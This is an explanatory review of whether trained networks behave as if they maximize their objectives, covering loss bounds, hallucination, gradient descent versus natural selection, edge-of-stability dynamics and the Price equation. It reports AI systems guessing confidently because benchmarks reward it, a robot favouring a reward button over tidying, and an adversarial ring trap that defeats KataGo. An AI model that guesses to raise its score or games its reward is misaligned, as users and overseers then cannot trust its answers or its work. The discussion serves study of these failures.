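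The matching internal states take the result beyond as-if behaviour, but they don't show that the network maximizes its objective in the procedural sense. Those states track the coin, for example through the numbers of heads and tails. A network needs to represent what it is predicting to give the best prediction, but nothing in the experiment required it to represent its loss. Bandits are closer to the disputed case because the network has to take account of payoffs. The Bayes-optimal policy is still a rule from past payoffs to the next choice, though, and a network can follow it without working out, at each choice, which action would bring the most reward.

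*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft et al., 2025) examines what happens before a network reaches the optimum. The researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on mixtures of tasks. In the coin example, one strategy is to memorize the coins used in training and work out which of them is in play. Another is to use a general rule for any coin, like the formula above. The researchers modelled the network as a weighted average of such strategies, with weights that depend on how well each strategy fits the data and how complex it is. Without using the network's parameters, they matched its predictions almost perfectly throughout training. As the number of distinct tasks grew, networks took disproportionately longer to move from the general rule to memorization.

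Memorizing a large but finite set of training coins would give the lowest loss on those coins, yet for much of training the networks used the simpler general rule. This supports a qualified form of the as-if description, in which the networks act as if they are minimizing loss plus a penalty for complexity. That description predicts their outputs better than one based on loss alone. The complexity penalty is a larger correction than the penalty on big parameters, because here it determines which of two strategies the network uses.

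### Why a good predictor makes things up

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that factual errors are a consequence of low loss. A famous person's birthday appears in the training text many times, but many people's birthdays appear just once, and the dates follow no pattern that a network could learn. The paper argues that if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, one should expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The argument links producing valid answers to judging whether a given answer is valid, which looks easier. Apart from some small corrections, a model's rate of producing errors is at least about twice its rate of misjudgement.

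Low loss matters to this argument because it supports calibration, which means that events to which a network gives a probability of 30% happen about 30% of the time. If a network gave too much total probability to the answers it rates as likely, scaling those probabilities down by one common factor would lower the loss. Because this improvement is easy, one can expect this limited kind of calibration without assuming that training found the best network overall. A program that stored a fixed list of questions and answers, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never state a false birthday, but it would predict ordinary text terribly. Training for low loss therefore pushes a network towards plausible guesses where its users would prefer silence.

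The paper attributes guessing by finished assistants to a different objective. Most tests that developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, guessing a birthday with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so a guess that is 75% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, and any less certain guess loses points on average.

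This second argument has less support than the one about pretraining. It shows what would maximize the score on such tests, but assumes that developers' use of those tests shapes models accordingly. Separately, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the pretrained model was well calibrated on a set of exam questions and that later training made its calibration worse, so predicting the finished assistant's confidence from the pretraining loss would have given the wrong answer. This is consistent with the idea that each stage of training has its own effect.

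### How far real networks are from the optimum

The bounds on a text predictor depend on its excess loss, and calculating that requires the entropy of the text. An experimenter can compute the entropy of coin flips, but nobody knows the entropy of Internet text because no formula gives the true probability of each next word. In 1951 Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of English text and estimated its entropy at between about 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, a range too wide to help here.

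Differences between networks are easier to interpret. The entropy is the same for two networks evaluated on the same data, so the difference in their losses equals the difference in their average divergence. If one network reaches a loss of 1.95 and another reaches 1.90, the worse one is at least 0.05 nats above the minimum. A comparison like this can prove that a network is far from optimal, but not that it is near optimal. The losses must also be measured on text that the networks did not train on, since loss on memorized text can fall well below the entropy.

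Researchers do estimate the floor by extrapolation. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula to the losses of many networks of different sizes:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and 1.69 is the loss that the formula gives for a network with unlimited parameters and data. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the other terms add up to about 0.25 nats. Pinsker's inequality then guarantees only that the average total variation distance is at most about 0.35. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula to data they reconstructed from the original paper's graphs and got a floor of about 1.82, which leaves about 0.16 nats and a bound of 0.28. Both bounds assume that the fitted floor equals the true entropy of the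 text. If the entropy is lower, the excess loss is larger and the bound is weaker.

The earlier example of 0.02 nats was far more favourable than anything these fits allow for Chinchilla, though Chinchilla is an old model and newer ones may be closer to the floor. So the case that low loss makes networks trained on real text as-if maximizers rests more on the success of forecasts like McCoy and colleagues' than on measured closeness to the optimum.

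### Rare inputs

A network with a small average excess loss can still make very large errors on rare contexts. If a kind of context supplies one token in a million, an average excess of 0.02 nats allows a divergence of 20,000 nats there, enough for the network to give the right token a probability of practically zero. The average constrains frequent contexts more tightly, since the divergence can exceed 1 nat on at most 2% of tokens. These bounds don't apply outside the training distribution.

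KataGo, a Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself, plays better than any human. Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program to find weaknesses in it. The attacker could run KataGo's network and learned only from its games against KataGo. It won more than 97% of them, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to play at a superhuman level. It won by drawing KataGo into forming a ring of stones around some of the attacker's own, then surrounding the ring, which KataGo treated as safe until it was too late to save. The attacker did not otherwise play Go well, and human amateurs could beat an early version of it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and used it to beat top programs without help from a computer.

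Positions of this sort seldom or never arise when KataGo plays itself, so misjudging them had little or no effect on its training loss. KataGo may come close to maximizing its chance of winning by the looser definition, which averages the shortfall over the situations of training. It does not meet the stricter definition, and its failures occur in a recognizable kind of position rather than as scattered mistakes. A good average is also little assurance against an opponent. A weakness that appears once in a million positions hardly matters in ordinary games, but an opponent who knows about it can steer every game into such a position.

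*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three later defences: adding hand-made examples of the trap to KataGo's training, training it in repeated rounds against new attackers, and replacing its network with one of a different design. Some of these defences stopped the attacks already known, but none held up against an attacker freshly trained to beat it, and most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring. The training had lowered the loss on the positions it included without giving KataGo a general understanding of encircled groups. KataGo misjudged who was winning, which a program can do whatever its goal is, so these failures don't suggest that it had a goal other than winning.

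### "Just" a next-token predictor

Some people conclude from low prediction loss that a language model is really a next-token predictor and therefore can't be anything more. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) oppose the view that these systems simply predict the next token, a view they attribute to the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, among others. They ask why nobody goes a level lower and calls a language model a mere number cruncher. Their answer is that its designers optimized the number crunching for prediction, which gives it the function of predicting. By the same reasoning, if later training optimizes the model to answer questions or give advice, it should gain those functions too.

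The argument uses two household products as examples. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but its makers turned it into a children's toy by adding colours and moulds. WD-40 was designed to displace water, and although many people use it as a lubricant, its makers seem not to have changed the basic product for that purpose. On this account, WD-40 is still a water displacer. A language model that has been through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning is more like Play-Doh.

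Goldstein and Levinstein hold that a configuration of a network's parameters gets its function from its role in minimizing the loss during training, but they deny that language models merely predict the next word. Predicting the words of a physics textbook is easier for a system that represents some physics, so training on prediction can select for representations of the world as a means of predicting well. Their account therefore agrees with the Play-Doh comparison on most points about finished assistants. The two accounts differ over models that have had only pretraining. Under the Play-Doh comparison, such a model has no function beyond prediction, while Goldstein and Levinstein can still hold that its internal states have the function of tracking features of the world.

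Grzankowski and colleagues have another argument that does apply to pretrained models. A model trained to answer questions about baseball and one trained to give baking advice both predict tokens, so "it predicts the next token" cannot explain why only the first can say who pitched a no-hitter in the 1970s. They compare this explanation with the "gene's eye view" in biology, which treats genes as the only units of selection and so, in their opinion, overlooks how a whole organism works. They argue that a model has also learned a network of associations among tokens, and that this network explains how it assembles a sensible paragraph.

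Their example is a weaker objection to explaining models by their objective than it first appears. The two models have the same loss function, but one trained on baseball text and the other on recipes, and McCoy and colleagues always included the training distribution in the problem a model has to solve. Given the distribution, one can predict which model knows about whisking eggs. The example is a stronger objection to using the objective to explain how a model makes its predictions. Networks that predict equally well may organize their knowledge differently, and that organization matters for some purposes, such as forecasting which odd prompts will make them fail.

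In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) call it the "Redescription Fallacy" to infer a limit on what a system can do from a deflating description of it. A piano is a set of hammers striking strings, but it still produces harmony. The loss decomposition supports their point. A network with a very low loss must give a high probability to "51" after "17 + 34 =" wherever such sums are common in the text, but the formula does not restrict how it does this. The network might add the numbers or have memorized the sum. In the second part of their work, Millière and Buckner argue that redescribing a model as a next-token predictor therefore cannot settle disputes about its mechanisms, and that researchers have to intervene on its internal states, as was done with the Othello network.

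## Gradient descent as local search by a single network

Low loss can support an as-if description only if training reaches it. The second premise of the selection argument is that training finds what it favours. One reason to doubt this is that gradient descent is a local search. It changes one network in small steps, much as Alchian's nearsighted grasshopper climbs whatever rock it is on. Natural selection is also a local search, since offspring differ only a little from their parents, and it did not produce people who maximize their fitness. Whether we should expect the same of networks depends on how similar the two processes are.

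### Directed steps and random mutations

Mutations are random with respect to whether they help the organism, whereas a gradient step goes in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The gradient's advantage over random changes grows with the number of parameters. If we shift all N parameters of a network by small random amounts, typically only about 1/√N of the shift's length lies along the gradient. With a million parameters, the random shift changes the loss by about a thousandth as much as a gradient step of the same length, and half the time it raises the loss.

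*Gradient descent in Gaussian random fields as a toy model* (2018) compares gradient descent with random search on randomly generated loss surfaces. With 500 parameters, random search would need more than 10⁴¹ tries on average to match the expected result of one well-sized gradient step, compared with about three tries with one parameter. But this random search draws unrelated points from the surface, whereas natural selection keeps small improvements and builds on them.

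Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analyzed a search that builds on its improvements. The search adds a small random number to each parameter of a single network. It always keeps a change that does not raise the loss, and it keeps one that raises the loss by ΔU with probability e^(−βΔU), so a larger β makes it less likely to keep such a change. If the mutations are small enough, the average path over many runs is the path of gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, where σ is the typical size of a mutation. Any single run also wanders, because the random part of each step is much larger than the systematic part. The search is therefore much less efficient than gradient descent.

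Biologists reached a similar result for populations. Russell Lande's equation from the 1970s gives the change in a population's average traits in one generation as

Δz̄ = G ∇ ln W̄

Here W̄ is the population's mean fitness, and G is a table of the heritable variation in each trait and how the traits vary together. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, points out that this is gradient ascent, and he attributes the common view of evolution as gradient-free to the history of evolutionary computing. He also proves that the usual minibatch gradient descent, with a particular kind of noise added, faithfully simulates an evolving population. The proof covers only asexual reproduction, so it does not apply directly to humans.

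Plain gradient descent moves every parameter in proportion to its slope, but in Lande's equation a trait's change also depends on its heritable variation. If two traits vary independently and matter equally for fitness, but one has ten times the heritable variation of the other, that trait changes ten times as fast. A trait with no heritable variation doesn't change at all, however useful a change would be.

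*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) classes gradient descent as cumulative selection on a network's parameters. It considers the objection that the gradient biases the variation, and replies that such cases still meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for selection, though we would not call them natural selection. Grouping gradient descent with natural selection tells us little about how close either process gets to an optimum, which depends more on how much information each step uses.

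### One score for a whole organism

Natural selection depends on how many descendants each organism leaves. If an animal carries one helpful mutation and one harmful one, that number does not separate their effects, although sexual reproduction can separate the mutations in later generations. By contrast, backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the gradient, gives the slope for every parameter using only as much computation as a few runs of the network.

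One can estimate the gradient from scores alone by perturbing the parameters many times and noting which perturbations do better. But *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (2026) calculates that the number of perturbations must grow in proportion to the number of parameters to keep the error constant. At that rate, a network with a billion parameters would need something like a billion trials for each accurate gradient. *Scaling of hardware-compatible perturbative training algorithms* (2025) found the same proportional growth in simulations, but when the researchers perturbed the activity of a network's units instead of its weights, the number of perturbations needed grew only with the square root of the number of parameters.

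In practice, much smaller numbers can work. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned language models with billions of parameters using an evolution strategy, which scores randomly perturbed copies of a model and moves its parameters towards the copies that score well. According to *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026), earlier work of this kind was competitive with reinforcement learning using only 30 copies per step, where people had thought thousands were necessary. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, improved some capable models with just two copies, and attribute much of the disagreement over the number needed to reward design.

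One explanation is that the number of parameters overstates the difficulty of the problem. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives the example of a linear model in which every input is duplicated. This doubles the number of parameters but makes the problem no harder. Fine-tuning may be similar, because pretraining has already built most of the abilities involved and perhaps only a few directions of change still matter. These successes therefore show that selection by score can adjust a capable network, but they are much weaker evidence that it could build one from random parameters.

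### Noise and starting points

Chance affects both gradient descent and evolution. Estimating the gradient from a small batch of examples introduces random error, which shrinks with the square root of the batch size. In evolution, an animal with useful traits may die in a flood, and a less fit one may have a large family. Biologists call the resulting random change in gene frequencies genetic drift. As a rule of thumb, because of drift, selection has little effect on a fitness advantage much smaller than 1/(2N), where N is the number of breeding individuals. For a population of 10,000, that threshold is 0.005%.

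Minibatch noise vanishes if a network fits every training example as well as possible, because each example's gradient is then zero, and so is the gradient of any batch. Genetic drift, by contrast, continues even when a population has reached a fitness peak, because births and deaths still involve luck.

Populations also search from many places at once. The geneticist Sewall Wright argued that small, isolated groups could drift across a valley of low fitness, climb a higher peak on the other side and then spread their genes to the rest of the population. Ronald Fisher thought selection in large populations mattered more and drift much less. Engineers typically train a large network from one random starting point. Minibatch noise may move it out of a shallow dip in the loss, but there are usually no other networks searching elsewhere that could replace it if it does badly.

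### What theory guarantees

The standard guarantee for gradient descent concerns the gradient, not the loss. Let K be the greatest curvature of the loss, meaning the fastest rate at which its slope can change, and let the learning rate be 1/K. Each step then lowers the loss by at least |g|²/(2K), where |g| is the length of the gradient. The total fall cannot exceed the starting loss L₀ minus the lowest possible loss L*, so after T steps

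smallest |g|² so far ≤ 2K(L₀ − L*)/T

For example, if K is 10 and the loss can fall by at most 2, the network must reach a point where the gradient has length 0.2 or less within 1,000 steps, and 0.02 or less within 100,000 steps. The bound does not limit the loss at those points. A point where the gradient is zero, called a stationary point, may be the global minimum, a local minimum, part of a flat plateau, or a saddle point, where the surface curves up in some directions and down in others.

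Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016) proved in *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* that gradient descent from a random start almost never ends at a saddle point with a direction of downward curvature, if the steps are small and the loss is smooth. It may still spend a long time near one. One example is a model from Barrett and Dherin's *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (2020) that multiplies its input by two parameters, a and b. If the output should be 1 for input 1, the loss is (1 − ab)²/2, which has a saddle point at a = b = 0, where the loss is 0.5. If both parameters start at one millionth and the learning rate is 0.01, they take about 1,160 steps to reach 0.1, while the loss falls only from 0.50 to 0.49. About 300 more steps bring both parameters to 0.9 and the loss to 0.02. An engineer who stopped after 1,000 steps might wrongly conclude that training had found a minimum.

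Proofs that gradient descent reaches the global minimum of a neural network's training loss need special conditions. *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Zhai and colleagues, 2018) proves this for networks with a single hidden layer trained on squared error, but the number of units in that layer must grow with the sixth power of the number of training examples. For 1,000 examples, this means about 10¹⁸ units before counting other factors. Each parameter in such a wide network hardly has to move, so the part of the loss surface that training crosses is nearly bowl-shaped. Later proofs allow much narrower networks, but they do not establish that current language models reach a global minimum of their training loss.

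### Where paths get stuck

Most researchers nonetheless worry less about bad local minima in large networks than in small ones. At a local minimum, the loss cannot curve downwards in any direction. If a fair coin decided whether the loss at a stationary point curved up or down in each of 100 directions, it would curve up in all of them about once in 10³⁰ times. Real curvatures are not independent, and up and down are not equally likely. But Dauphin, Pascanu and colleagues argued in 2014 that something similar holds on high-dimensional surfaces, where stationary points with high loss nearly always have a direction in which the loss falls, and most local minima have a loss close to the lowest possible.

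Extra units can also create directions in which the loss decreases. *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (2020) shows for a simple kind of network, under some technical conditions, that adding a single unit turns a local minimum that is not global into a saddle point. Choromanska and colleagues (2015), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, trained many small networks on images of handwritten digits from different random starting points and found that the final losses varied less as the networks got larger. This is good evidence that a particular run was not unlucky, but weaker evidence that the runs came near the best attainable loss, since they could all have fallen short by a similar amount.

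On some tasks, gradient descent fails in every run. One example is deciding whether a hidden subset of the bits in a string contains an odd number of ones. A small network can compute this exactly, but a network that has the subset right except for one bit is correct only half the time, which is no better than guessing, so getting close does not lower the loss. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, showed that the gradient contains almost no information about which subset is the right one. In their experiments, networks with around 30 input bits did no better than chance after a reasonable amount of training. The premise that training finds the solution its objective favours is therefore false for this task. Natural selection would also struggle here, because small improvements do not raise the score.

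Local search works better on ordinary text, since a predictor that has learned a little grammar has a lower loss than one that has learned none. But some passages resemble the bit puzzle. If a web page shows an encrypted message followed by its solution, a network that has almost learned the decryption method may predict the solution no better than one that has learned nothing about it. Reinforcement learning adds another obstacle, because a policy can't learn from successful attempts it never makes.

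### The loss that discrete steps follow

Even when gradient descent makes good progress, its path differs slightly from the one the loss alone would give. If the steps were infinitely small, the network would follow a smooth curve called the gradient flow. Real steps have a finite length, and during each one the network keeps moving in the direction that was steepest at the start. Barrett and Dherin showed that the resulting path lies closer to the gradient flow of a modified loss,

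L + (η/4)|∇L|²

where η is the learning rate and ∇L is the gradient. Over one step, the gap between gradient descent and the flow on the original loss is of order η². The gap from the flow on the modified loss is of order η³.

This is easy to check for L = (k/2)x², which has gradient kx and curvature k. A gradient step takes x to (1 − ηk)x. Over the same stretch of time, the gradient flow takes it to

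e^(−ηk) x = (1 − ηk + η²k²/2 − …) x

which is wrong from the second-order term on. The modified loss is (k/2)(1 + ηk/2)x², and its flow takes x to

e^(−ηk − η²k²/2) x = (1 − ηk + η³k³/3 + …) x

The second-order terms cancel, so the modified flow matches the real step up to second order. In the first section's example, where the loss is w² and k = 2, one step at a learning rate of 0.2 took w from 10 to 6. The original flow gives about 6.70 and the modified flow about 6.19.

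The modified loss describes the path of gradient descent, but each step still follows the gradient of the original loss exactly. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026), which uses Barrett and Dherin's result to calibrate a measuring method, notes that comparing each step with the gradient itself would leave no difference to measure. The extra term appears only when one asks which smooth descent the steps resemble.

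The correction also leaves the target mostly unchanged. The added penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so the original and corrected losses have the same global minima. Barrett and Dherin stress that the penalty does not help gradient descent escape local minima. It can change which of many minima the network reaches, and in their two-parameter model, larger learning rates led to minima where the loss surface is less steep nearby.

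*On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) derives the same modified loss. *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) explains that with minibatches, the penalty applies to the gradient of each batch. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) extends the analysis to Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter.

### The edge of stability

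For larger steps, the modified loss no longer describes gradient descent. With a learning rate of 1.1, the network with loss w² moves further from the minimum with each step, as in the first section, but the modified flow would take w from 10 to about 0.1 in the time of one step. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent diverges whenever the curvature exceeds 2/η, which is about 1.8 here. The curvature of w² is 2, so the network cannot settle at the global minimum even if it starts very close to it.

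In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues reported that the sharpness typically rises during gradient descent on neural networks until it reaches 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then hovers there. The sharpness is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. They called this regime the edge of stability.

In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) trace the process in a small image classifier trained with a learning rate of 0.01, which sets the threshold at 200. At around step 2,900 the sharpness passes 200, and the network starts to bounce between the sides of a narrow valley. The bounces grow until the loss rises. Then the sharpness suddenly falls below 200, the bounces shrink, and the cycle begins again. The loss still goes down over the long run.

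The bounces themselves bring the sharpness down. Suppose that the network swings a distance x to either side of the valley floor. The gradients across the valley point in opposite directions on the two sides, so they cancel over time. But a smaller term, ½x² times the gradient of the sharpness, has the same sign on both sides, and it pushes the network towards flatter regions. Cohen and colleagues averaged out the bounces to obtain a smooth curve, the central flow:

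dw/dt = −η [∇L + ½σ² ∇S]

Here S is the sharpness and σ² is the average squared size of the bounces. When only one direction is at the threshold, σ² takes the one value that keeps the sharpness from rising past 2/η. The central flow is therefore gradient flow with a limit on curvature. Its loss never rises, but at any given point it falls no faster than it would without the limit.

At the edge of stability, then, training favours low loss only among networks whose sharpness is at most 2/η. This is a larger qualification than the modified loss, because it can exclude a global minimum altogether. The limit also depends on the learning rate η, which engineers choose for other reasons, and the same network could settle at a sharper point if trained with a smaller one.

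The two accounts disagree about ordinary training. Barrett and Dherin thought that their approximation held for much of the range of typical learning rates. Cohen and colleagues found that it was only slightly more accurate than gradient flow below the threshold, where gradient flow was already accurate, and that most of the difference between gradient descent and gradient flow arose at the edge of stability. They also offered another explanation for why adding a gradient penalty to the loss improved networks in some experiments. The penalty lowers the sharpness at which gradient descent becomes unstable, so the benefit may come from the tighter limit on curvature. In one of their runs with the penalty, the sharpness levelled off at about 78 instead of 200.

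The derivation of central flows is informal, so the case for them rests on their close agreement with experiments. Those experiments used small networks and computed the gradient from all the training data at once, and the agreement was worse at large learning rates and with the cross-entropy loss that language models use. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, derive central flows for Adam and other methods with momentum, which carry part of each step into the next, and connect these flows to a finer description that tracks how the bounces grow and shrink. Researchers have seen similar behaviour with minibatches, but it remains unclear how tightly the limit constrains the training of a large language model.

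### Evolution as evidence about networks

The comparison with evolution is central to a dispute about the "sharp left turn", the idea that training will at some point create an inner process that gains abilities much faster than training itself can supply them. Supporters often cite humans, whose abilities grew enormously in a short time by evolutionary standards. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that this happened for reasons specific to evolution. Each generation of animals learns a great deal, but that learning is lost when they die, and selection only slightly changes the traits of the next generation. On Pope's account, human abilities jumped when culture began to preserve some of what individuals had learned. Gradient descent already keeps what a network learns from one step to the next, so it has no comparable loss of learning to overcome.

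That argument concerns abilities, but Pope has also written in a forum comment that "evolution analogies are bad" more generally. He contrasts "white-box" optimization, which can use a system's internal workings to change it, with "black-box" optimization, which uses only measurements of how well the system performs. He holds that white-box optimization is better at controlling a system, even if the people using it do not understand how the system works. The arithmetic of random and directed steps supports him on efficiency. Gradient descent also sets the strength of every connection in a network directly. Natural selection cannot do this for a brain, because a human genome has about three billion letters and a brain has roughly a hundred trillion connections, so it can only shape how brains grow and learn.

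Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that Pope's standard is too strict. He argued that if understanding why something happened in one case meant we could no longer cite it for another, we would have to discard nearly every argument from past cases. Pope replied that two cases can look alike but have entirely different causes. He imagined a carmaker called EVO-Inc, from whose results other carmakers could learn nothing because the causes of those results are absent elsewhere.

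Both points seem right, and together they suggest asking which causes of the human failure to maximize fitness also operate in networks. Selection is slow, genetic drift hides small advantages, and a genome has no direct access to the brain's connections, but these limits are absent or weak in networks. If people fail to pursue fitness because selection was too weak, their failure is weak evidence about how networks behave.

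Another cause does operate in networks. While eating sugar increased fitness, selection did not favour a desire for fitness over a taste for sugar. Similarly, a robot that pursued the button and one that pursued tidiness would earn the same reward in every training room, so even a more precise optimizer could not use the reward to favour one over the other. The learning process may still favour one for some other reason, such as simplicity, but then the reward does not explain the result.

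Gradient descent is stronger than evolution, which matters when reward and trash disposal differ slightly during training. Suppose the button works without any trash in one room in 100,000. A robot that presses it there earns about 0.001% more reward, and in a population of 10,000, drift would hide an advantage that small. Gradient descent could in principle accumulate it over many steps, although minibatch noise may swamp it too, and the robot would first have to try the button. So the comparison with evolution probably understates how closely training can fit a network to its objective in the situations it meets. In that one room, however, a better fit to the reward makes the robot press the button, which its owner doesn't want.

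## Selection without a population of rivals

The argument that firms behave as if they maximize profit does not require any firm to improve. Suppose that ten bakeries each supply a tenth of a town's bread and sell loaves for $2. Five of them bake a loaf for $1, and the other five, which have older ovens, spend $3. The bakeries with older ovens lose money and close, and the survivors double their output. The average cost of a loaf falls from $2 to $1, although no baker has changed a recipe or even calculated a cost. An economist who visits later finds only low-cost bakeries and can describe them as minimizing costs without asking how they are run. Alchian and Friedman could set aside how managers make decisions because competition eliminates high-cost firms.

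When a network has a high loss, training adjusts its parameters and continues with the same network instead of removing it. The network is like a town's only bakery, which has an old oven and a council that covers its losses. No rival can take its customers, so the bakery can keep spending $3 on a loaf. Its costs will fall only if someone changes how it bakes.

### The Price equation

In 1970 the population geneticist George Price published an equation that separates these two sources of change. Suppose that a population contains several types, and that type i makes up a share qᵢ of it and has a trait of size zᵢ. Let vᵢ be the type's relative fitness, the factor by which its share grows. A type that doubles its share has a v of 2, and one that dies out has a v of 0. The shares always add up to 1, so the average of v is 1. The Price equation is

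Δz̄ = Cov(v, z) + E(v Δz)

The left side is the change in the population's average trait. Cov(v, z) is the covariance of fitness and trait, which is the average of v × z minus the average of v times the average of z. It is positive if types with more of the trait grow faster. In the last term, Δz is the change in the trait within each type, and E is an average over the starting shares. Multiplying by v gives more weight to types that grow and none to types that die out.

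The equation follows from the definitions. The new average is the sum of qᵢvᵢ(zᵢ + Δzᵢ), and the old one is the sum of qᵢzᵢ. The difference is the sum of qᵢ(vᵢ − 1)zᵢ plus the sum of qᵢvᵢΔzᵢ. The first of these sums equals the covariance of v and z because v averages 1.

For the ten bakeries, let z be the cost of a loaf. The survivors have v = 2 and the others have v = 0, so the covariance is (½ × 2 × $1 + ½ × 0 × $3) − $2, or −$1. No bakery changed its own costs, so the last term is zero. If each survivor had also cut its cost by ten cents a loaf, the last term would be −$0.10 and the average cost would have fallen to $0.90.

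With only one lineage, the share is 1 before and after, so v is 1 and the covariance is zero. The last term, the change within the lineage, accounts for the whole change. For example, when gradient descent moved the one-parameter network of the first section from 10 to 6, this term was −4.

The Price equation doesn't determine whether changes within a lineage are improvements. In gradient descent they usually are, even without rivals, because each step follows the slope of the loss downward. But a network stuck at a local minimum has no rival to replace it, whereas a bakery that has perfected its old oven can lose to a competitor with a new one.

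### What Frank's extension preserves

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives from Price's equation a general form for the change in a set of parameters θ:

Δθ = M f + b + ξ

The force, f, is the slope of performance with respect to the parameters. The metric, M, rescales the force in each direction. The bias, b, includes effects such as momentum, and ξ is random noise. In a population, M is the covariance matrix of the traits, f is the slope of fitness against the traits, and their product is Price's covariance term. In plain gradient descent, M is the learning rate, f is the downhill slope of the loss, and the other terms are zero.

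Frank reconciles this with the zero covariance of a single network by shrinking the population. As the variants get closer to their average, the slope of fitness across the population becomes an ordinary gradient, and the variances shrink towards zero. Suppose a trait has a variance of 0.04 and fitness rises by 3 for each unit of the trait. Selection then shifts the average by 0.12. If the variance is 0.0004, the shift is 0.0012, and with identical members it is zero. A single network with a learning rate of 0.04 and a slope of 3 still moves by 0.12. The formula is the same, but the network's 0.04 is a setting an engineer chose, whereas the population's measures how much its members differ.

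Frank's work therefore restores the algebra of the analogy with natural selection, but not the elimination of rivals. He describes the law at this stage as "simply a notational partition of change into specific parts". He also treats some features of training as substitutes for a population, including the batch of examples that estimates the gradient and the history of past steps that the optimizer Adam uses. These supply information about the shape of the loss surface, but none removes a badly performing network and replaces it with a better one.

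Frank's account includes one kind of maximization. Under his law, a well-chosen update gives the largest gain in performance for the distance the parameters move. This is a property of individual training steps, so it does not imply that the network produced by many steps maximizes anything.

Even in a real population, the covariance term is weaker evidence of maximization than it looks. Suppose the trait in the bakery example is profit per loaf, and half the loaves earn $1 while the other half lose $1, so the average is zero. Moving all production to the low-cost bakeries, with the price still at $2, raises the average to $1. If those bakeries then compete until a loaf sells for $1, the average returns to zero. Selection contributed +$1 and the change in price contributed −$1. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (Frank, 2026) shows that Ronald Fisher's "fundamental theorem" of natural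 selection has the same structure. Fisher isolated the effect of changing gene frequencies while holding each gene's average effect on fitness constant, and in 1941 he insisted that he had never written about the evolution of mean fitness.

Frank also shows that backpropagation rests on the same mathematical rule, and he stresses that the split has no causal meaning until someone decides what to hold fixed. The split cannot settle whether a trained network resembles a surviving firm. A defender of the analogy has to identify competitors, and there are several candidates.

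### Circuits inside a network

One candidate for what selection acts on is the network's circuits, the groups of connections that carry out particular computations. An early version of this idea is the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed in 2018. They trained small image classifiers, deleted the connections with the smallest weights, reset the rest to their original random values, and trained again. The remaining subnetwork, often less than a fifth of the original size, learned about as fast and as well as the full network. It did worse if they gave it new random values. This suggests that large networks train well partly because they contain many subnetworks, a few of which happen to start with values that suit training. But Frankle and Carbin removed the connections themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that subnetworks compete during ordinary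 training.

Better evidence comes from "grokking", in which a network gets every training example right but fails on new ones, then suddenly succeeds on new ones too after much more training. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) explain this as a contest between a memorizing circuit, which forms quickly, and a generalizing circuit, which forms slowly. Once both fit the training data, the penalty on large parameters favours whichever needs smaller parameters to give equally confident answers. The memorizing circuit has to store every example, so it needs larger parameters as the dataset grows, while the generalizing circuit does not. Above some critical dataset size, the penalty therefore favours the generalizing circuit.

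This explanation also predicts that a network can go from generalizing back to memorizing. Varma and colleagues took networks that had already grokked and continued training them on a dataset below the critical size. The networks went back to memorizing, and their accuracy on new examples collapsed. Training had favoured the generalizing circuit because it reached low loss with small parameters, and this led to accuracy on new examples only while there was enough data.

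The less efficient circuit does not always disappear. In a simplified model that Varma and colleagues use, suppose the memorizing circuit needs twice the parameter size of the generalizing one to produce the same output. If a circuit's output grows in proportion to its parameters, the penalty on parameter size is lowest when the generalizing circuit supplies 80% of the output and the memorizing circuit the other 20%. If output grows with the square of the parameters, as when two layers multiply together, the penalty is lowest when the generalizing circuit supplies all of it.

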